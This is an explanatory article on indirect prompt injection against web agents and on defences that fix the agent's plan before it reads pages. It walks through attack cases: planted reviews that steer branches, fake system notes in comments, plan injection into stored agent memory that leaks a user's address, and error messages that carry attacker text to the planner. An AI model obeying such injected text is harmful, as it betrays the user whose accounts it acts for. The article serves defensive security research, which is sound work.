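# Prompt injection against web agents that fix their plan in advance

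## How an agent that plans before reading the web works

A web agent is software that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to operate websites for a person. The user types a request in ordinary language, such as booking a hotel or buying something, and the agent opens pages, fills in forms and clicks buttons until it has finished. Much of what it reads along the way comes from strangers, so an attacker who expects agents to visit a page can plant text or images there to make the model do what the attacker wants. This is called indirect prompt injection.

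In one family of defences against prompt injection, the agent writes its whole plan from the user's request before it reads any web page or other untrusted content, then carries the plan out without revising it. This fixed plan is a program of actions, loops and branches. Researchers call the approach plan-then-execute, compile-and-execute or single-shot planning.

### The reactive loop

Most web agents work the other way round. They follow ReAct, a pattern whose name joins reasoning and acting, and Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reduce it to a loop much like this one:

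```
1  while not done:
2      obs = observe_page()
3      act = model(goal, history, obs)
4      execute(act); history.append((obs, act))
```

A reactive agent like this one looks at the page, picks one action, performs it and looks again. The user provides `goal`. `obs` contains whatever is on the page, and line 3 passes it to the model in the same call that picks the next action.

On a shop's product page, the model reads the seller's listing, customers' reviews, paid advertisements and the shop's own recommendations, along with text inside images and page elements that no human visitor sees. It receives all this together with the user's request, so instructions and data share one natural-language channel. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing long-running agents, identifies this shared channel as the root cause of the problem. Line 4 then keeps the page in the history, so the model can still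 read a planted sentence several steps later.

An attacker can therefore work with only a comment box. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) phrased their injections as help rather than as commands, for instance as a fake system note recommending a new website for a more complete analysis. Injections like these got agents to leak passwords and local files, impersonate the user and switch on the camera. The agent acts with the user's logged-in accounts, which makes it a confused deputy, the security term for a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its authority. The designer cannot simply hide third-party text from the model, because a task like comparing reviews requires reading it.

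### Two models and an interpreter

Fixed-plan agents rely on a separation that goes back to a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). Willison proposed using two language models: a privileged model that takes the user's request and can use tools, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted content and has no tools. A controller, which is regular software, sits between them.

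In Willison's worked example, the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`. It then has the quarantined model summarise `$VAR1` into `$VAR2`, and has the controller display `$VAR2`. The privileged model handles only the variable names and never sees the email or the summary, either of which could carry an injection. Willison allowed one exception: if the quarantined model sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model. He acknowledged that the design adds complexity and makes the assistant less convenient, and he called his own solution "pretty bad".

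Willison's privileged model still picks its actions one at a time, but without seeing untrusted content. Writing the complete plan in advance came with CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python, which a purpose-built interpreter then runs. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call this code-then-execute and treat it as a generalisation of plan-then-execute, where the plan is just a list of tool calls. Some descendants of the dual-LLM pattern still plan one step at a time. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), who adapted CaMeL to agents that work from screenshots, contrast CaMeL with Fides, whose planner writes one line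 per turn with the earlier results redacted.

A fixed-plan agent has a planner, a plan, an interpreter and a quarantined model. The planner is a trusted model that writes the plan from the user's request and a description of the available tools, and never sees page content. The interpreter, which contains no AI, runs the plan step by step. When a step requires understanding untrusted content, the interpreter sends a question to the quarantined model and stores the reply in a variable. Piet and colleagues want the interpreter to reject any reply that does not fit the declared form, and to disable functions such as Python's `eval`, which runs text as code.

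| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| User | Planner | The request |
| Planner | Interpreter | The finished plan |
| Interpreter | Website | Actions that the plan contains |
| Website | Interpreter | Page content, stored as data |
| Interpreter | Quarantined model | A question from the plan, with page content |
| Quarantined model | Interpreter | A value, such as yes or no |

Nothing the agent reads on the web goes back to the planner. This is the point of the design, but it is awkward on the web because the planner has to provide for screens it will never see, such as a cookie banner or login page that may or may not appear. In Foerster and colleagues' version, the plan calls the quarantined model to check whether the screen matches an expected state, then branches depending on whether the result is OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. Another call returns the screen coordinates of a button to click.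 Their plans averaged about forty conditional branches, compared with about four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, a test set where agents use named tools such as one for sending email.

### A purchase written as a program

Take a slightly harder version of a task from Piet and colleagues: buy the best-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200, skipping any whose reviews report defects. A planner could write this:

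```
1  items = search("noise-cancelling headphones")   # ACTION; parameter: the phrase
2  cheap = [i for i in items if i.price < 200]     # BRANCH: keep or drop
3  for item in by_rating(cheap):                   # loop, highest rating first
4      reviews = get_reviews(item)                 # ACTION; parameter: item
5      defects = quarantined("Do these reviews report defects?", reviews)
6      if defects == "no":                         # BRANCH: buy or go on
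7          buy(item)                               # ACTION; parameter: item
8          break
```

A parameter is a value that an action uses. The planner wrote the search phrase on line 1 itself, so nobody on the web can change it. For `item` on lines 4 and 7, the planner wrote only the name, and the shop supplies the value. Line 5 is the only call to the quarantined model, and the interpreter accepts only "yes" or "no" in return.

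Suppose the shop stocks three pairs. Item A costs $180 and has an average rating of 4.6, B costs $150 and has a rating of 4.4, and C costs $2,000 and has a rating of 4.9. Line 2 drops C despite its rating, and line 3 puts A ahead of B. If A's reviews are honest and mention no defects, the quarantined model returns "no", line 7 buys A, and the program stops without fetching B's reviews. If the model returned "yes" instead, the loop would move on to B.

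The program relies on the shop offering `search`, `get_reviews` and `buy` as operations with known effects. Most websites don't offer such operations, and many agents have only clicks and keystrokes, whose effects depend on what the page shows at that moment.

### Control flow and data flow

A program's control flow is the order in which its instructions run, and its data flow is the movement of values through those instructions. An attacker who can get text into `eval` can make the program do anything its permissions allow. If they can only corrupt a variable, they are limited to what the program's existing code can do. A false balance can get a withdrawal approved, for example, but it cannot make a banking program send email if the program has no code for that. Piet and colleagues compare a reactive agent to a program that passes web pages to `eval`. When the plan is fixed, an attacker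 can only change the values the plan uses.

An agent has control-flow integrity if every action it executes belongs to the plan derived from the user's request. The term comes from conventional software security, where Abadi and colleagues used it in a 2005 paper that *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) cites. When running the headphone program, such an agent can search, fetch reviews and buy, but it cannot open the user's email, whatever a review contains.

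Data-flow integrity requires more. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a guarantee that untrusted data can neither influence which branch runs nor dictate the security-critical values of an action. Read strictly, this would rule out the headphone program even when it works as intended, because the user asked for line 6 to be decided by reviews that strangers wrote. The paper's defence enforces a looser rule, under which an untrusted value may select a branch or fill in a parameter as long as it stays within limits set during planning.

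*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "data flow integrity" differently, to mean a rule that tracks where data came from and stops sensitive data from reaching unauthorised destinations. An agent could follow this rule fully and still buy the wrong headphones.

Buying the wrong headphones is an example of outcome manipulation, which means changing the result of the user's task without adding any action to the plan. If an attacker gets the quarantined model to answer "yes" about item A, the agent buys B, following only steps that were in the program. Foerster and colleagues use the term "branch steering" for attacks that work through a plan's branches in this way. Other attacks work through parameters. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant emails today's schedule to the user's boss. The plan fixes the recipient,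 but an injection in the calendar can rewrite the message. Willison, discussing CaMeL, describes a worse attack that CaMeL's designers found against his 2023 pattern. The user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. When the quarantined model reads the notes, an injection there makes it return the attacker's address instead.

### Who the attacker is

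A threat model sets out who the attackers are and what they can do. The usual one for web agents assumes that third parties who can post content, such as reviewers, commenters, sellers, advertisers and forum users, are hostile, and that the user, the site's operator and the model provider can be trusted. Piet and colleagues justify trusting operators and model providers by their reputation, since either would have little to gain from attacking its own users.

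Papers differ in what they assume about the attacker. Foerster and colleagues let the attacker own entire websites, though not every site the agent visits. Their attacker also knows the task and the tools and can roughly predict the plan, partly because each site supports a limited range of tasks and partly because planners tend to solve similar problems in similar ways. Zingrillo and colleagues assume the attacker knows the defence but not the particular plan the agent is following. Shapira and colleagues assume an attacker who sees none of the agent's workings and simply posts content.

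The planner in a fixed-plan agent acts on whatever the user's request contains, so a user who pastes an attacker's text into the request gives the attacker control of the plan, as Willison warned in 2023. The planner also reads tool descriptions, and *SPA* points out that malicious ones can bias its choice of tools before the agent has read any page.

### Fooling the model and fooling anyone

Piet and colleagues also exclude false or misleading content that would deceive a person or a program without AI. A review of a $2,000 pair of headphones that instructs the model to ignore the budget is in scope, but fake praise for the second-best pair within the budget is not, because it could also fool a human shopper. They treat this kind of misinformation as a problem of information integrity, which needs its own means of verifying content.

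This is reasonable, because no arrangement of planners and interpreters can make a review true, and an agent that does no worse than a careful shopper has arguably done its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar argument about a product recommender that processes each review in isolation and reduces it to fixed categories such as "good price". A malicious review can still be assigned every category, but its author could have got the same result by writing a good review.

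It is difficult to tell the two kinds of content apart. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, compares two notices from a website selling airline tickets at £100. One adds an order to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. The promise contains no instruction and is malicious only if it is false, which a reader cannot tell from its wording. Schlichtkrull tested 19 models of that period on 60 invented scenarios of misleading content. Without added safeguards, the models passed on between 62% and 98% of the attacks to the user. Product reviews are no easier to judge. According to the subtitle of *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), fake ones are indistinguishable to humans and machines.

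OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which works by manipulating people. If so, asking whether a text would also fool a person will separate injections from ordinary lies in fewer cases. Piet and colleagues count outcome manipulation as injection, and one of their examples might well mislead a hurried human reader too. It is a forum post that mentions many books but is phrased so that only one seems to be recommended.

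Qu and colleagues try to state the line formally, under the name judgment integrity. Let *q* be the user's query, *d* the untrusted data and *J*(*q*, *d*) the agent's decision. Call an insertion δ task-irrelevant if it leaves unchanged the answer that a correct reasoner would give. The agent must then satisfy

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

for every such δ, where *d* ⊕ δ is the data with the insertion added. This handles crude cases well. A sentence in A's reviews that orders the model to answer "yes" has no bearing on whether A is defective, so it should change nothing.

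Suppose a rival seller posts an invented complaint that A's left earcup stopped working within a week. The question in line 5 is whether the reviews *report* defects, so "yes" is now the correct answer, and the agent buys B even though no one has fooled the model. If the question were whether A is defective, the agent should disregard the complaint, though nothing in the reviews shows that it is invented. Under Piet and colleagues' rule, the fake review is ordinary misinformation and out of scope. Zingrillo and colleagues would count it as an attack, because their definition includes any adversarial content that satisfies a branch condition and so steers the plan as the attacker intends, whether or not it contains an instruction.

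## What a fixed plan guarantees, and on what conditions

A fixed plan guarantees control-flow integrity, which means that no action outside the plan can run. Chow, Zhu and colleagues built Baya, a web agent meant to provide this guarantee (*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, 2026). They require that only the user's request and a trusted description of the website determine which operations the agent can perform and how those operations depend on each other.

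Some notation makes this exact. Let *q* be the user's request, *T* the trusted description of the available tools, and *P* the plan that the planner writes from these two. Let Act(*P*) be the set of action statements in *P*, and let Run(*P*, *d*) be the set of action statements that execute when the pages contain *d*. The guarantee is then

*P* = Plan(*q*, *T*), and Run(*P*, *d*) ⊆ Act(*P*) for every *d*.

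The attacker controls part of *d*, but the planner writes *P* without using *d*, so the attacker cannot add anything to Act(*P*). Whatever *d* contains, nothing outside that set runs.

### Why a deceived model does not break it

An attacker who chooses every answer the quarantined model gives still cannot make the interpreter execute a statement that is not in the plan. The interpreter starts at a statement in the plan and handles one statement at a time. If the statement is an action, the interpreter performs it. If it is a question for the quarantined model, the interpreter stores the answer in a variable. If it is a condition, the interpreter checks the variable and moves to one of the statements that the plan lists as next. Neither storing an answer nor moving between existing statements adds a statement to the plan.

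In the headphone program, an attacker who chooses every answer on line 5 can cause one of three outcomes. If the answer is "no" for item A, the agent buys A. If it is "yes" for A and "no" for B, the agent buys B. If it is "yes" for both, the program ends without a purchase. The attacker cannot get the agent to buy item C, because line 2 compares its price with 200 in ordinary code.

The guarantee does not limit how often an action runs or what it acts on. If a seller posts fifty more cheap headphones and gets a "yes" for each, line 4 runs up to fifty more times. Only the `break` on line 8 keeps the purchases to one.

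The argument also depends on four conditions. The planner must see no page content, and the interpreter must never run generated code. No model may use the live page to work out how to carry out a step. Outsiders must not be able to write to the stored plan or to any memory that the planner reads. An agent that violates any of these conditions is again exposed to control-flow hijacking.

### The planner sees no page content

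A separate planner is not enough to meet this condition. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) includes a two-agent baseline in which one model writes plans and another carries them out in the browser. The planner is instructed to base the plan on the user's task, its earlier plans, the results of past tool calls and the latest HTML, which is the code of the current page. A stranger's comment on that page therefore reaches the planner. If the comment causes the planner to add a step that changes the account's email address, the second model will carry out the attacker's step like any other part of the plan.

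Baya's planner is a coding agent that writes a Python program and tests it on simulated responses. It can read the task, the approved descriptions of the website's operations and the files in its own directory. It has no access to websites, the network, credentials or the memory of earlier sessions. Chow and colleagues include these rules in the planner's prompt, but also enforce them with restrictions on the operating system and network, so the separation does not depend on the model obeying the prompt.

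Page content can still reach the planner indirectly, through the tool descriptions. Few websites publish a complete list of their operations, so a developer might have a model explore the live site and write the missing functions. Piet and colleagues warn that a planted review could get this model to write a `get_reviews` function that also sends data to the attacker. Every later plan that called `get_reviews` would leak data, even if its planner had never seen a page. They want people to write such functions by hand or validate them before the planner can use them. Chow and colleagues built Baya's website interface by hand, and automating that work safely is an open problem.

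### The interpreter never runs generated code

A planner could write this program before reading anything:

```
1  while not done:
2      page = read_page()
3      step = quarantined("What should the agent do next?", page)
4      exec(step)
```

Like `eval`, Python's `exec` runs text as code. Although these four lines never change during the run, line 4 executes whatever the quarantined model returns, so the program is still a reactive loop. Piet and colleagues make the same point about programs that call sub-agents and execute their output. Their ban on `eval` therefore covers `exec` and every equivalent.

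Banning `exec` does not rule out every plan of this kind. A plan could give the quarantined model a list of all the agent's tools and call whichever one the model picks. This would satisfy the formal guarantee, because every call would belong to the plan, but the attacker could choose any tool. The guarantee protects the user only if the planner writes a narrow plan. The complete plan exists before the agent reads anything untrusted, so a person or a program can at least check it for such steps in advance. Piet and colleagues list such audits among the advantages of fixed plans over reactive agents.

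Baya's programs rarely call a model. Chow and colleagues examined 627 programs that Baya wrote for tasks on four test websites. Only 13 contained a call to a model, and 11 of those made the call when they ran. The others filtered, sorted and matched text with ordinary code. An attacker could still feed false data to the 616 runs that made no call, but no model was reading the page for an injection to deceive.

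### No model decides from the live page how to carry out a step

Many planning agents write their plans in words. In an example from *Plan-and-Act* (2025), a user asks the agent to follow the top contributor of a GitHub project. The planner's first step is to go to the Contributors section, and its second is to identify and follow the top contributor. A second model, the executor, reads the page's HTML and turns each step into clicks.

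Even if this planner had never seen a page and nobody could alter its two steps, the agent would still be vulnerable. An attacker could post a comment on the project claiming that the contributors list has moved and that visitors must first use a link to grant a certain account access. The executor is a reactive agent with a shorter goal, so it would read the comment in the same call that chooses its next click. If it followed the comment's instructions, it would give away access to the project without any change to the plan. The interpreter could not block the click, because "go to the Contributors section" does not specify which clicks are allowed. A step such as `buy(item)`, by contrast, names a function that trusted code defined before the run.

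The name "plan-then-execute" covers both kinds of agent. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) say the executor may be a simple loop, a small model that matches steps to tools, or a complete ReAct agent. They credit the pattern with control-flow integrity because the agent settles its plan before it reads untrusted data. But if the executor is a ReAct agent, that plan is only a list of subgoals.

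Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the executor only the tool the current step needs, so that it cannot send an email during a step that uses a calculator. This works well when each tool does one thing, but almost every step in a browser needs the click tool. Piet and colleagues note that a click can complete an order on one page and delete something on another, even at the same spot on the screen.

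This ambiguity probably explains why Piet and colleagues renamed their proposal from plan-then-execute to compile-and-execute. A plan can be a to-do list, whereas compiling implies a program whose instructions have a definite meaning before it runs. Piet and colleagues give no reason for the new name, but their revised paper lists *Plan-and-Act* among the designs that leave a path for injection. They also write that a high-level plan fixed in advance stays open to attack if a model reads the live page to decide how to carry out its steps.

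Foerster and colleagues' screenshot agents fall between the two. The interpreter performs only the clicks in the plan, but the quarantined model supplies the coordinates and so determines which button each click presses.

### Outsiders cannot write to stored plans or memory

An agent stores its plan and history between steps, and sometimes between sessions. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who can only add text to this saved context and cannot change the user's request, the web pages, the system prompt or the agent's code. They argue that such access is realistic because agents often keep their context on the user's own device or with a third-party cloud service, where a malicious browser extension or a badly secured database could expose it.

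Patlan and colleagues tested two open-source agents, both running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Agent-E has a planner that breaks the task into steps for a separate browsing model. Browser-use has no such planner and picks each step by consulting its memory. The researchers use the term "plan injection" for adding steps to Agent-E's plan.

The first experiment tested only Agent-E. For each of four attacker goals, Patlan and colleagues wrote 15 test cases and ran each one five times. When the injected step fitted the topic of the user's task, the agent gave the attacker's opinion in 94.7% of runs and advertised the attacker's product in 78.7%, but gave a false factual answer in only 18.7%. The agent sent private data to the attacker in 35.6% of runs, and in 53.3% when the injection used a chain of plausible steps. In a recipe search, for instance, the injected plan would have the agent look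 for restaurants serving the dish, look up the user's address to find the nearest one, and send the address to the attacker's site. Injecting a step to send the address that had no connection to the task never succeeded.

A second experiment compared plan injection with ordinary prompt injection on 45 browsing tasks in which the attacker tried to obtain the user's name, address and date of birth. With no defences, both attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on both agents. Patlan and colleagues then marked page content as data and added safety rules to the system prompt. Prompt injection became far less effective, but a single chained injection into stored context still succeeded in 46% of cases on Agent-E and 63% on Browser-use.

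Neither agent has a fixed plan. Agent-E's planner reviews its progress after every step and can revise the plan, which gives it a chance to reject an added step that looks out of place. A fixed-plan agent's interpreter does not do this. If an attacker could add a line to its program, the interpreter would run it, so well-formed insertions would presumably succeed at a higher rate than any Patlan and colleagues measured. Both Chow and colleagues and Piet and colleagues suggest saving compiled programs and reusing them to cut costs. Those saved programs would need the same protection as any other executable file.

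Attackers without direct access to an agent's memory store can sometimes write to it through the agent. Patlan and colleagues describe an earlier attack on ElizaOS, an agent for financial transactions, in which a malicious message entered the shared conversation history and later redirected other users' cryptocurrency payments. Similarly, a web agent that saves notes from the pages it visits and gives them to its planner the next day exposes the planner to content from those pages.

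### When the plan fails

A plan written without seeing the website will sometimes be wrong. In one example from Chow and colleagues, a shop's documentation marks the quantity field as optional for adding clothing to a wishlist, but the live site returns an error if the field is missing. Tests on simulated responses cannot reveal this. To repair the program, the planner has to learn about the failure, and whatever it learns comes from the website. Replanning therefore opens a channel from the web back to the planner.

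Baya restricts what passes through that channel. When a program fails, the planner receives its previous program and an error message, then writes a new version. It may do this at most three times. The message may contain only diagnostics that the trusted code behind the website's operations wrote, such as a notice that a required field is missing. It may not include product descriptions, reviews, usernames or any other value that came from the site. The program may report how many results a search returned, including zero, but never their contents.

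One of the paper's own examples shows how narrow the margin is. The program tries to filter a product search by category, the shop does not support that, and the planner reads:

```
{"message": "Invalid filter field: category"}
```

The message repeats the word "category" from the request, which is harmless because the planner chose that word when it wrote the program. If the program had instead taken the field name from a seller's listing and sent it to the shop, the same message would deliver the seller's text to the planner just as it was writing new code. That text could contain an instruction to take a new action. The next program could then include the attacker's step, and the interpreter would run it.

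Chow and colleagues forbid such echoes in their contract for all operations, and their threat model excludes operations that break it. On a real site, someone would have to check each operation for echoes. Ordinary web software often repeats rejected values in its error messages, and the copy of GitLab they used has 1,028 operations in its API.

Even with clean messages, an attacker may be able to make the program fail, perhaps by posting a listing that it cannot parse. This would trigger a new plan, but the attacker would have no influence over its wording. Replanning therefore weakens the guarantee slightly: every action belongs to one of at most four programs, all of which the planner wrote without reading page content.

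Another approach is to anticipate more failures before the run. Zingrillo and colleagues' system, COBRA, samples several plans for the same request and combines them, because any single plan may omit a screen or a possible failure. Piet and colleagues suggest running several programs and choosing the best result, but only for tasks that the agent can repeat without side effects.

Some failures will remain. A reactive agent that searches for "COVID location tracker" and finds nothing can try "COVID location", while a fixed program stops unless its planner thought of that. It would be tempting to hand the task to a reactive agent at this point. Piet and colleagues warn that doing so silently would reopen the path for injection, and they propose three fallbacks:

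- The agent halts and reports a structured error to the user.
- The planner compiles a new program from trusted signals alone, such as an error code and the user's clarification.
- The agent enters a reactive mode after the user explicitly confirms, with reduced privileges. It might be limited to read-only operations, or have to ask before each change it makes.

Halting keeps the guarantee intact, and so does recompiling if the signals are as clean as Baya's rule requires. The reactive mode gives up the guarantee and relies on reduced privileges to limit the damage. Even with read-only access, an agent can leak a secret by opening a web address that contains it, so the read-only operations would have to exclude arbitrary addresses. Asking before each change is a weaker safeguard because people get used to approving requests, as Piet and colleagues point out elsewhere. An attacker who can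 make the program fail can also trigger the request to switch modes.

### Baya on the WASP benchmark

Chow and colleagues tested Baya's security on WASP, a benchmark from Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025). WASP runs private copies of GitLab, a software development platform, and Postmill, a forum similar to Reddit. The attacker is an ordinary user who can create issues, posts and comments but cannot change the page layout or edit other people's text. The benchmark has 21 attacker goals, including deleting the user's project, adding the attacker as a project owner and changing the email address on the user's account. The user's own tasks are deliberately easy, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue.

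Evtimov and colleagues pair each of 21 attacker goals with two user tasks and write each injection in two formats, for a total of 84 attacks. One format is a plain message claiming that the agent must visit a certain address and do something there to complete its task. The other hides the instruction inside a link, so that an agent with no memory still sees it in the address of the next page.

WASP measures success in two ways. For the intermediate rate, a model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and judges whether the attack diverted it from the user's task. For the end-to-end rate, fixed rules check whether the attack achieved its goal on the website. In the original tests, attacks diverted agents in 17% to 86% of cases but achieved their goals in at most 17%. Evtimov and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "security through incompetence", meaning that the agents were too clumsy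 to finish the attacker's task.

Baya scored 0% on both measures with all three models tested. Chow and colleagues compare it with two reactive agents, one using only the browser and the other also using the programming interface that they built for Baya. They put the attack success rates of these agents at 25.5% and 16.2%. Both figures are plain averages of intermediate rates:

| Model | Website | Reactive, browser only | Reactive, browser and API | Baya |
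|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GitLab | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Postmill | 25.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GitLab | 4.2% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Postmill | 27.8% | 52.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | GitLab | 46.0% | 2.1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Postmill | 50.0% | 36.1% | 0% |
| Average | | 25.5% | 16.2% | 0% |

The end-to-end rates are much lower. In eleven of the twelve reactive configurations, no attack achieved its goal. The exception was DeepSeek V4 Flash on Postmill with API access, where two of 36 attacks (5.6%) succeeded. Baya therefore had few or no completed attacks to prevent. The intermediate rates still matter because an agent that starts to follow an attacker may complete the attack once it becomes more capable, but the 25.5% figure is not the share of attacks that did harm.

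Baya completed between 50% and 100% of users' tasks under attack, depending on the model and website, so its 0% attack success rate did not come from refusing to work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on GitLab, the attack success rate was also 0% for both reactive agents and for Untrusted Content Masking, a third reactive agent, which hides strangers' text from its main model.

The attacks in WASP are fixed texts, written by hand to redirect reactive agents, and stronger attacks exist. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a model to write injections for AgentDojo. These succeeded 58% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best hand-written template. Better wording would probably make attacks on the reactive agents succeed more often. It should not get Baya to delete a project, because a program for adding a thumbs-up has no statement that deletes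 one. An attacker who knew Baya's design would target other parts of it, such as its error messages or the few programs that consult a model, and WASP has no attacks aimed at either. Baya's developers also tested the system themselves, and several of them, including Piet, wrote the position paper that argues for the design.

Baya's 0% applies only to control-flow hijacking. Chow and colleagues exclude outcome manipulation from their security goal, so if an injected review led Baya to buy item B instead of item A, they would not count it as a successful attack. WASP barely tests outcome manipulation. The nearest case is on the forum, where one user task is to leave a friendly comment and one attacker goal is a comment calling the post's author a liar. If the planner took the friendly text from the user's request, the attacker has no way to change it. A better test would require the program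 to choose which post to comment on, or to compose the comment from what it read there, because page content would then affect a branch or a parameter.

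## How page content chooses the branch

A fixed plan limits which actions an agent may take, but the content of the pages it reads often determines which of those it takes. Chow and colleagues accept this in Baya's design. How much control this gives the pages depends on how many branches a plan has and what they contain. Baya's programs rarely call a model, but an agent that works from screenshots needs dozens of branches, most of which depend on how the quarantined model reads the screen.

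### Why a blind planner writes so many branches

Foerster and colleagues discuss a task that reads, in full, "Browse the natural products database." It comes from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in Chrome, LibreOffice and other desktop programs. The agent starts on drugs.com, but the planner does not know that, or whether a browser is open or a cookie notice covers the page. On drugs.com, the right link sits two levels down in a list of drug categories, and the site's search does not show it by name.

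The planner can't look at the screen before choosing each step, as a reactive agent would, so it has to write steps for each possibility. GPT-5's plan for this task checks whether the screen shows a website, the desktop or an empty search page, and has a separate route for each. It checks for a cookie notice at three points, each time with four descriptions of the button and two ways of finding it. If no "Browse" button is visible, it scrolls and tries again. Foerster and colleagues give this as an example of a good plan, and Gemini 3 Pro's plan for the same task as an example of an insufficient one, partly because it has too few branches.

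They then measured 886 plans from their agent, CaMeL-NOVA, 886 from an unoptimised version of it, and 242 that CaMeL produced for AgentDojo:

| Average per plan | AgentDojo, named tools | Screen tasks, unoptimised | Screen tasks, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a model's output | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

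Part of the increase comes from moving from named tools to a screen, and the rest comes from the instructions to the planner. Early plans often failed because they assumed the computer's state, so Foerster and colleagues told the planner to check it at every stage. These checks make plans more likely to work, but they also raise the number of places where a page can affect which branch the agent takes from about 8 to about 24.

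Plans for Chrome averaged 52 branches, of which 34 depended on a model's output, more than for any other program in the benchmark. These counts may understate how many branches a page can influence, because about a quarter of CaMeL-NOVA's branches test whether a click or keystroke worked. The agent judges that partly by whether the screen changed, which someone who controls the page can presumably influence too.

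### Observe, verify, act

CaMeL-NOVA's planner follows a routine called observe, verify, act. Simplified, the part of a plan that deals with cookie notices looks like this:

```
1  seen = observe("Describe the current page")         # quarantined model: text
2  check = verify(seen, "A cookie notice is visible")  # quarantined model: OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN
3  if check == "OK":                                   # BRANCH: interpreter compares two words
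4      spot = find("button that accepts cookies")      # quarantined model: coordinates
5      if spot is not None:                            # BRANCH
6          click(spot)                                 # ACTION; parameter: spot
```

On line 1, the quarantined model looks at the screen and writes a short description. On line 2, it compares this description with a sentence that the planner wrote in advance, and returns one of three words. If the word is "OK", the interpreter moves to line 4. Otherwise, it skips to the end. On line 4, the quarantined model looks at the screen again and returns the position of a button, or nothing.

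No model picks the branch directly, but whoever controls the word on line 2 controls the branch. Attackers can control that word indirectly through a false description on line 1, because `verify` has no access to the screen and only compares the planner's sentence with that description. Foerster and colleagues added the step to catch wrong guesses by a planner that cannot see the screen. It does so with or without an attack, but it does not check whether the description itself is true.

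The planner also has to decide in advance how to handle "UNKNOWN". In GPT-5's plan, the agent looks for a cookie button only if the check returns "OK", so "UNKNOWN" is treated as a no. After a click, the same plan treats "UNKNOWN" as success and moves on. When a plan does this, an attacker who cannot get a definite false answer may only need to get "UNKNOWN".

### From one review to 2^*k* paths

The headphone program has a branch of this kind on line 6. Suppose a seller of B posts a review on A's page, worded so that the quarantined model returns "yes" on line 5 even though A's honest reviews mention no defects. The unchanged program then skips A and buys B.

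The agent's log contains one search, two requests for reviews and one purchase under $200. It would contain the same entries if A really were defective. An auditor who compared the log with the plan would find nothing wrong.

*Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on web agents, includes a similar case in which a malicious review is meant to make the agent cancel a purchase. The attack counts as successful only if the agent actually removes the item or cancels the purchase, not if it just recommends doing so. The same rules count an agent that cancels cleanly as having completed its workflow coherently, so a monitor that looks for erratic behaviour would probably miss the attack. No review can make the headphone program cancel anything, but a false "yes" on line 5 has much the same result for A's seller.

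*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced Fides, a system whose planner can restrict the form of the quarantined model's answer. Fides records that form in the answer's label. A security policy may then let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source affect a consequential action, on the grounds that the answer carries at most one bit of information, which limits the source's influence.

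The bits add up over a plan. Suppose a plan asks *k* yes-or-no questions one after another, each controls a branch, and the attacker can influence every answer. There are two possibilities for the first answer, two for the next whatever the first was, and so on, which makes

2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2^*k*

combinations, each of which can send the agent down a different path. Three questions give 8 paths and ten give 1,024. If a run reached 24 such branches once each, independently of one another, there would be about 16.8 million.

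This is an upper limit for *k* questions, and a program's structure can keep the real number far lower. With *n* affordable headphones, the headphone program goes through up to *n* questions and stops at the first "no". Its 2^*n* combinations of answers lead to only *n* + 1 outcomes, because it buys either one of the *n* items or none.

What matters for security is the worst of these paths. Let *a* be a list of *k* answers, π(*a*) the path that the interpreter takes when it receives them, and *H* the harm done by following a path. An attacker who controls all the answers can cause

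max *H*(π(*a*)), taken over all 2^*k* lists *a*.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) assumes an attacker who can make the quarantined model return any answer of the permitted type. Against such an attacker, a plan is only as safe as its worst reachable branch, even if benign pages would rarely lead there. If the attacker can influence only some of the answers, the worst case is the most harmful branch reachable by changing those answers while the others keep their true values.

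The number of bits is therefore a poor measure of harm. One bit can determine which of two similar pairs of headphones is chosen, or whether a loan is approved. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of information flow in agents, describes Fides's exemption for yes-or-no answers as an escape hatch and notes that Fides's evaluation never used it. The paper argues that reviewers have to examine relaxations like this one.

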